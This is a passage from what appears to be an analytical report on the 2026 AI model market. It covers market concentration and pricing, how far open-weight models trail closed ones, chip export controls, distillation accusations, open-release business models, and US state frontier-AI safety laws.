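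The remaining 5% of spending adds at most 25 points. The market is therefore about as concentrated as one with two or three equal firms. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 2,800, so concentration rose sharply in a year, partly because Google lost more than half its share.

Vercel's gateway was much less concentrated in July when measured in tokens than in dollars. The concentration index for tokens was between roughly 1,800 and 2,000, equivalent to about five equal firms. Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google together contributed about 1,790 of that, and the other developers could add at most about 230 because each was smaller than Google. In dollars, Anthropic's share alone contributed more than 4,200.

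Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 95% of the spending in the Menlo Ventures survey but only 53% of Vercel's July tokens. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A token from DeepSeek's cheapest model usually does less work than one from Claude Opus, so counting tokens exaggerates the fringe's importance to the economy. Counting dollars can understate the fringe's importance for misuse, since an attacker may need only a cheap model.

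### What a 55% share is worth

The dominant firm formula for the Lerner index, L = s / (e + (1 − s)f), estimates pricing power from market share. Suppose Anthropic is the dominant firm with 55% of sales (s), everyone else belongs to the fringe, and the elasticity of demand (e) is 1, close to the short-run figure that Demirer and colleagues reported. If the fringe's supply elasticity (f) is 2, the index is 0.55/1.9, or 0.29, and Anthropic charges about 40% more than its marginal cost. If the fringe's supply elasticity is 10, the index is 0.55/5.5, or 0.10, and the markup is 11%.

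| Who sets the price | Share | Index if fringe elasticity is 2 | Index if fringe elasticity is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | 55% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acting as one firm | 95% | 0.86 | 0.63 |

These elasticities are assumptions. Nobody has measured the fringe's elasticity, though fast switching by customers suggests the higher figure. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's traffic on Vercel has a half-life of six weeks.

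Anthropic's accounts suggest a much larger markup. Its computing costs for serving customers in the first half of 2026 implied an index above 0.8, but with a demand elasticity of 1 the formula cannot give a firm with a 55% share more than 0.55, even if its rivals cannot expand at all. The gap may arise because customers see Claude as different from its rivals and are less ready to leave than the formula assumes. The accounts may also understate the cost of serving one more customer. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The three companies could reach 0.8 by acting as one, but OpenAI's price cuts make it unlikely that they are doing so.

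### The summer surge and the autumn price cuts

In the dynamic version of the model, a leader that charges high prices lets the fringe grow and later has to charge less. Something like this happened in 2026. Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, 36% in July and 56% in August. Their share of spending was under 4% until June, then rose to 9% in July and 14% in August.

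Part of the summer's growth came from more expensive open models. Vercel attributes the whole July increase in open-model spending to the latest models from Moonshot (Kimi K3) and Z.ai (GLM-5.2), which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase for an open model. A price umbrella would let small rivals raise prices while winning customers, but a chip shortage could have the same effect.

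Customers began switching to cheaper models before the leading companies released new low-priced ones. The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. It fell another 23.2% in August. OpenAI then released the cheap models GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5. On Ramp, the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month.

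Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the most capable model at each of 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of the cost of a task on GPT-5. An open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of budgets at the end of June, 20% at the end of September and 3% on 31 October, the lowest share since the data begin in 2024. The October figure rises to 16% over a wider range of budgets, because tiny open models are still the best buy at the lowest budgets. Open models' share had also peaked earlier, including at 52% in September 2025, and each time it fell by about half or more by the next quarter.

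But prices rose at the top. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Toulouse School of Economics' pricing model predicts this combination of lower prices in the middle and higher prices at the top when customers in the middle can leave for a free alternative.

But open models kept most of their gains after the price cuts. Databricks, which sells data software and access to open and closed models, tracks the tokens that its customers send to the models it hosts. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that open models' share of these tokens rose from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September and was about 31% in early November. It cautions that the timing does not prove that OpenAI's cuts stopped the growth. At the end of October, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for the 27th week in a row,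 according to 吕's *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (2026).

If buyers simply chose the best model for their budget, open models should have lost far more. Slow switching is a poor explanation, because a model's traffic can halve in six weeks. Some companies may stay because they have adapted an open model to their own work or want to run it themselves. Village also gives every budget equal weight, while much of the volume is at the cheap end, where open models still win.

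The order of events fits the model, but closed developers might have cut prices anyway. OpenAI was also trying to take customers from Anthropic, and the cost of running an AI model of a given ability keeps falling.

### A leading group with a fringe

Anthropic comes closest to dominance in customer spending. It has received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway every month since December 2025, despite many releases by rivals. It might count as a dominant firm in coding agents, at least until the summer.

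OpenAI, though, does not behave like a small firm that takes the leader's price as given. On Databricks' own coding tasks, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded 89.1% of the time, but Luna cost $0.05 a task and Opus $1.62. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic's hard line on discounts has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. A dominant firm would not have to worry about one rival's discounts. In October, spending on Ramp grew 2.1% for OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% for Anthropic's.

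The 2026 data therefore fit a leading group with a fringe better than a single dominant firm. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly belong to the group. Google's place is doubtful on these figures, and SpaceXAI could join if its growth continues. The evidence that the members set prices in response to one another is weaker. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI's Astra appeared on Vercel's gateway, and both models had the same price per token. The companies may be watching each other's prices, or they may just face similar costs.

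Closed developers still charge more than five times as much per token as open ones and keep about 95% of business spending, so the two are not at parity. The market is not divided along national lines either, at least in the United States, where companies choose Chinese open models over American ones. These samples provide little evidence about buyers in China, who may well buy mainly from Chinese developers.

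## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Closed developers charge higher prices because their models are better. Researchers usually measure this advantage as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score on a test and an open-weight model reaching it. Most estimates fall between two and eight months, a slightly wider range than Epoch AI's alone. They differ because researchers use different tests and count the months differently.

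### Counting back from a score

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights were published. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag then grew by a day every day, reaching 93 days on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

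The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. It can therefore compare models that were tested on different tasks.

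CAISI uses a simple version, in which a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro completes a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93% of the time.

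### Why months do not convert into points

The gap in points is the difference between the best closed score and the best open score on the same day. If both kinds of model improved smoothly, a lag in months could be converted into a gap in points. Mozilla does something like this with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length, in hours of human work, of the longest tasks AI models can complete half the time. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

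The conversion fails for real models because their scores rise in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from 1 January until 1 July, when a new one scores 160. Two open-weight models come out on 1 August.

| Open model's score | When a closed model first reached it | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 1 January | 7 months | 11 |
| 151 | 1 July | 1 month | 9 |

A two-point difference changes the lag by six months. If a closed developer then released a model scoring 170 on 2 August, both gaps would grow by ten points overnight, but both lags would grow by only a day.

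The lag is hard to measure exactly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 trailed by between five and eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) recommends reporting both ends of such a range and also fitting smooth trend lines, which are less sensitive to single releases but can hide a real change of pace.

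Estimates of the gap also depend on how ties are treated. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting back to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI treats two scores as tied when the difference could easily be noise. It rated the same model on par with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by its measure the gap had closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

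Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months. For each day from January, it counted how long the best closed model had been significantly better than the best open one. The average would have been six months if an open model had needed a strictly higher score to count as catching up. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

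### The estimates

The lag in hacking ability is especially important because it determines how soon anyone can download a model with that dangerous skill. AISI tested two open-weight models in July 2026. One of them, GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short security tasks, at every level of difficulty. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

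CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached the same conclusion on security, rating the model on par with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In general ability, it rated GLM-5.2 on par with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

By October the best open model for security was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on a security version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162), while the closed leaders had reached 171. That is a lag of six to seven months, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

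The difference between AISI's four to seven months and Epoch's six to seven may just reflect different tests. But closed models made unusually large jumps in April, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, Axios reported. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer, and the later estimates are mostly six months or less.

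| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | 3.5 months (margin of error 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months in general ability, 4 in security |
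| AISI, July 2026 | Security skills | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on two general indexes | 1.2 to 1.6 months on one, 4.4 to 5.3 on the other |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Security skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |

### Is the lag shrinking?

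*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) found that the average lag of open models behind the best closed ones, measured across 18 benchmarks, had stayed just under five months since mid-2024. In coding the lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown. Dborin had first reproduced a popular chart from June 2026 that seemed to show open models about to catch up. The reproduction used Artificial Analysis' main index, on which the lag had been falling since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December. Dborin doubted that forecast, and on 3 December Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on a newer Artificial Analysis index.

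Cloutier and colleagues make a more careful case that the lag is shrinking. Because benchmarks go out of date, the researchers split the history of language models into three eras, each with its own set of tests, and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers count as the start of the era of AI agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

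Three eras are not many to base a trend on, and the measured gap depends on which closed model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and open models took six months to match it. The gap also depends on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues credit a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 with closing the gap to o1-preview, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that, on 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, neither this model nor any other open one had caught up with OpenAI's o1 models after 11 months.

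On some measures, open-weight models lagged further behind in late 2024 than they do now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind in June 2026. But Raschka's figures for leading releases show no steady decline since late 2024. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. Epoch's average lag rose slightly between its two estimates, by less than the margin of error. The lag has narrowed most clearly in coding.

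Cloutier and colleagues also suggest why the lag rises and falls. A closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out how it was done and catch up. A straight line fitted only to the catching-up phase would, if extended, show the lag falling to zero.

Projections can also overestimate the lag. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in about March 2027, 11 months after its release. This forward-looking lag, the time a follower will take to reach today's best model, is harder to estimate than the usual backward-looking one. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview was only about a point better than Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in November on the index that Raschka uses, so it may have reached Mythos Preview's level about four months earlier than projected.

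Mozilla's figures give another date for open models to catch up, the summer of 2027. In its fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. The forecast that failed in December was of the same kind.

### Who chose the tests

The choice of benchmarks can greatly change how far an open-weight model appears to trail. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months before it on the benchmarks DeepSeek published, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about as good as GPT-5, which was released eight months before it. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American developers to lead, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

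DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private CAISI programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap may be wider on the private test because DeepSeek trained its model towards the public tests, or because strong models score close to the maximum on older tests, which hides the differences between them.

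Developers can raise a model's public score by training it on practice tasks that closely resemble the test, but this improves the model less at other tasks. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, because their models tend to do worse on private tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Kimi K3 was trained this way, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot. Cloutier and colleagues, who have less reason to favour either side, preferred Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their combined score.

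Of the 35 results Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 measured vision or work as an agent, and none measured hacking ability or the handling of very long documents. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12. The two indexes that scaling01 used weight skills differently, which is probably why the lag was so much shorter on one. Artificial Analysis' main index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

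Some measurement errors make open models look worse than they are. AISI did not tune its setup to get the best performance from them, and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability because of this. In October 2025 Epoch had too few results to score several new open models, so the gap probably looked larger then than it was.

### Different work, different lags

In July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site where people compare models' work, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On a test of agents working in the command line, Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8, nearly a tie.

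The closed models were further ahead in professional work such as reports and analysis. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, so judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. When Epoch gave models tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones such as coding and data analysis.

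### Models that have not come out yet

These lags are all measured from when the public, or at least some customers, could first use the closed model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, probably a smaller relative, on 9 June. Counting from February instead of June would add three and a half months to an open model's lag behind that level of ability. For GPT-4, OpenAI finished training 218 days before release.

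Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, and some publish a model's weights after they start offering it as a service. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to release the weights on 27 July. Closed developers probably wait longer before releasing a model, partly because they do more safety testing, so open-weight developers' internal models probably trail closed developers' by more than the published estimates. This matters to a government judging how far ahead its leading developers are, though not to a customer choosing a model.

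## What holds open-weight developers back and what pulls them forward

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders while spending far less. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how many chips they can get, how much they can learn from the leaders' models, who pays for models that anyone may copy, and whether AI starts to speed up the leaders' research.

### Chips

The best chips for training AI come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China, where most leading open-weight developers are based. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers.

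In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Publishing the weights eases this problem, since hosting companies abroad can then serve customers on their own chips. Export controls therefore limit the training of Chinese models much more than their use.

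Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Moonshot was looking for such chips in Europe as late as November, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). In a July post quoted in *White House* (Stan, 2026), President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of going further. He wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

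A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

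The limit is low for training a large model. At the 16-bit precision common in training, 750 H100s running nonstop at full speed would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law.

Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the government announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company said Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

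Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the leaders as before, because the lag grows until the next release. Suppose every Moonshot model comes out three months behind the leaders. With a release every six months, the lag ranges from three to nine months and averages six. With a release every year, it ranges from three to fifteen months and averages nine. Releases from other developers would partly offset this, but the rule affects all the Chinese developers at once.

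More chips do not guarantee a short lag. Amazon has plenty, but Ergo came out much further behind the leaders than Kimi K3.1 Pro did, though Amazon may have cared more about cost than about the top score. The controls also don't stop China from making its own chips. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with chips from China's Huawei, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. CAISI placed that model eight months behind. The controls probably slow Chinese developers for now, but they also give them a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

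### Learning from the leader's answers

A developer that distils a stronger model trains its own model on the stronger model's answers, paying for each answer once and able to reuse it many times. This appealed to a former Alibaba engineer whom Reuters interviewed for a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The amount of data can be small. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

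American companies describe a much larger commercial distillation effort. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026).

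Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy and said that it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost.

The release dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, as scaling01 notes, which is very little time to train such a large model from scratch. If the accusation is true, Fable 5's answers probably went into the final stages, when a developer refines a model that already works. Answers from older American models, which the agencies also list, could have gone in earlier.

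The agencies' dates also conflict. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies either made a mistake or meant later versions of R1 and V3.

People disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. China's commerce ministry, in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that many American companies distil Chinese models too.

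The most useful estimate of how much distillation helps comes second-hand from DeepSeek's researchers. According to The News International, they calculated in October that their lag of three to six months could reach nine if they lost all access to American models' answers, which would mean distillation saves them three to six months. Z.ai may already be losing some of that benefit. It delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November, and one person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

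### Why the student trails the teacher

A developer cannot start distilling a teacher model until it can get the teacher's answers. It then needs time to collect them, train a student model on them and test the result, while the teacher's developer is already working on the next model. It also learns only how the teacher responds to the questions it is asked, which may be why distilled models can look better on popular benchmarks than in other work.

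A student model can still beat its teacher on some tasks, as Kimi K3 did on some benchmarks, because its developer can distill several teachers and add its own training. But the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Distilled answers resemble Alcoa's recycled metal, but one difference is that Alcoa could not control who collected its old saucepans, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can close suspicious accounts and restrict the use of their models' answers for training competitors. These measures work only to the extent that the companies can tell distillers from ordinary customers.

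One set of answers from a leader's model can also train any number of other models, whereas a pound of scrap makes at most a pound of new metal. Other developers can then distil the resulting models. But the answers go out of date as the leaders' models improve.

A leading AI developer also needs a different defence from a company in Alcoa's position, which could limit future scrap by selling less metal. Distillers need only a tiny fraction of the developer's answers, so selling a little less to everyone would cost it money without slowing distillers much. The developer gains more by choosing its customers carefully or keeping its newest model private for longer. When only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, few rivals could have learned from it.

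Distillation also complicates predictions about what would happen if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese developers build at home from those they derive from the United States. The more of their progress is derived, the more Chinese developers would slow down along with American ones.

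### Who pays for free models

A company may give a model away because it sells something people need to use it. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computing power, so a free model can bring them cloud customers. Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud, and a good model of its own could improve its bargaining position with Anthropic. Nvidia publishes open models called Nemotron and sells chips to the companies that run them.

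Open release also attracts users who improve and promote a model. The technology executive Alvin Graylin told DW that open release lets Chinese laboratories enlist people around the world to improve and test their models. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite. Beijing has encouraged open release, partly to gain influence abroad.

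Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no large cloud business to support their models. Much of their income comes from running the models themselves, in competition with hosts that paid nothing to train them. DeepSeek's price rise in August suggests that it wanted more revenue, was short of chips, or both. Such a price rise can last only while the other hosts are also short of chips or choose not to undercut it.

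A developer in this position can earn more by delaying publication of its weights. If Moonshot sold a new model as a service for four months before publishing the weights, instead of the 11 days it planned for Kimi K3, the public would get them almost four months later with no change in Moonshot's technical ability.

Meta kept Muse Spark closed, and other developers are also becoming less open. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba increasingly releases models first, or only, through its own service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek, however, made its licence more permissive.

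Xu and colleagues use an economic model to explain when a developer becomes less open. In it, a developer sells a company access to an AI model for building an application, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but it also lets the company reuse some of what it learns from the published material if it switches to the rival. The company's experience with the first developer's model, however, makes staying cheaper.

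| How much experience ties the customer to the model | The developer's best choice |
|---|---|
| Little | Be fully open, charge a high fee now and let the customer leave later |
| A moderate amount | Keep the high fee but publish less, so that leaving is harder |
| A great deal | Cut the fee and publish more, because the customer will stay anyway |

A developer therefore has the most reason to become less open when it first has customers it could keep. Forcing it to be fully open could backfire, because a developer that can't keep its customers stops charging a low fee to win their future business. The harm from the higher fee can outweigh the benefit of the extra openness.

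The model fits free weights poorly because it assumes that even a fully open developer can charge a fee, when many hosts pay the developer nothing. It also treats the quality of each AI model as fixed, which leaves out a major reason Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights secret, the risk that a rival could use them to build a better model.

Governments could end open release more abruptly than a change in business strategy would. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Beijing is considering limits on exporting models and weights, and that the industry has warned regulators against them. Such a rule could stop nearly all the leading open-weight developers from publishing abroad at the same time. Already downloaded models would remain available, and Amazon and Mistral could continue releasing open models.

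The US government defends open-weight models but threatens sanctions on Chinese companies that covertly distil American models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### Will AI research widen the lead?

Leading developers could widen their advantage by using their models to speed up research into better ones, especially if they keep their best models from rivals.

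Some forecasters expect this soon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The research organisation METR has also argued that AI plausibly more than doubles the output of Anthropic's researchers.

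Epoch AI's tests give a less dramatic picture. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

The forecasts and the tests are compatible because they concern different things. Epoch tested whether AI could invent something by itself, but a model that cannot do so may still save researchers months of programming. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and people are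 poor judges of how much AI helps them. Speed-up estimates based on such surveys therefore deserve caution.

The followers' speed matters as much as the leader's. Suppose an open-weight developer starts four months behind the leader, both make one unit of progress a month, and AI then doubles the leader's pace.

| The follower's new pace | Lag after a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 16 units |
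| One and a half times as fast | 5 months | 10 units |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 4 units |

If AI helps only the leader, the gap in ability quadruples while the lag doubles. If AI helps open-weight developers equally, the gap stays at four units but the lag halves, because the leader gains those four units in half the time. So a shrinking lag in months could mean that everyone is moving faster, not that open-weight models are catching up.

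Followers will probably get at least some of the benefit, because they can use publicly available closed models for their own research, as well as the open-weight models they publish. The security agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software.

Revenue may separate the leaders from the followers even if AI research tools do not. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. More revenue buys more computing power, and a developer that competes with other companies hosting its own model has much less revenue to spend.

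### Signs that the lag is changing

A single long lag would prove little, because Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by anywhere from four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven. Even the nine-month lag that DeepSeek's researchers fear would fall within that range. Convincing evidence would have to cover several releases from more than one developer, using the same tests each time.

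| What happens to the lag | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| It grows | New open-weight models come out further behind each time, and the gap in scores widens. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 arrive late and do not make up the lost time. Chinese developers publish their best models late or not at all. |
| It holds | Releases continue on roughly the old schedule despite the chip rule and the blocks on distillation, and both the lag and the gap in scores stay within their usual range. |
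| It vanishes | Open-weight models match new closed ones at release on private tests as well as public ones, in several kinds of work, and remain level after the leaders' next releases. |

If restricted access to chips is the main problem, Chinese developers should release large models less often but do about as well for the computing power they use. If restricted distillation is the main problem, their models should get worse for a given amount of computing power, especially in skills where the leaders have just improved. American restrictions on both tightened at about the same time, so one late model won't be enough to tell which mattered more.

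The published lag would also stay the same if the leaders used new models internally for longer before selling them. A government that wants to know the true lag would need the leaders to disclose when their staff began using each model.

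## What happens when a safety rule binds only the largest developers

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This gives the state some information about what they do with models before selling them. But the strictest duties in SB 53, and in similar laws in New York and Illinois, apply only to developers above a certain size. Customers and people who want to misuse a model can move to developers below it.

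### Who the laws cover

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with companies under the same control, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of its risk assessments.

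| Law | Who has the strictest duties | What it adds | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same | Registration with the state, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
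| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforced since 2 August 2026 | Above 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of the three state laws makes a developer wait before releasing a model. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise the developer for not following it. The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

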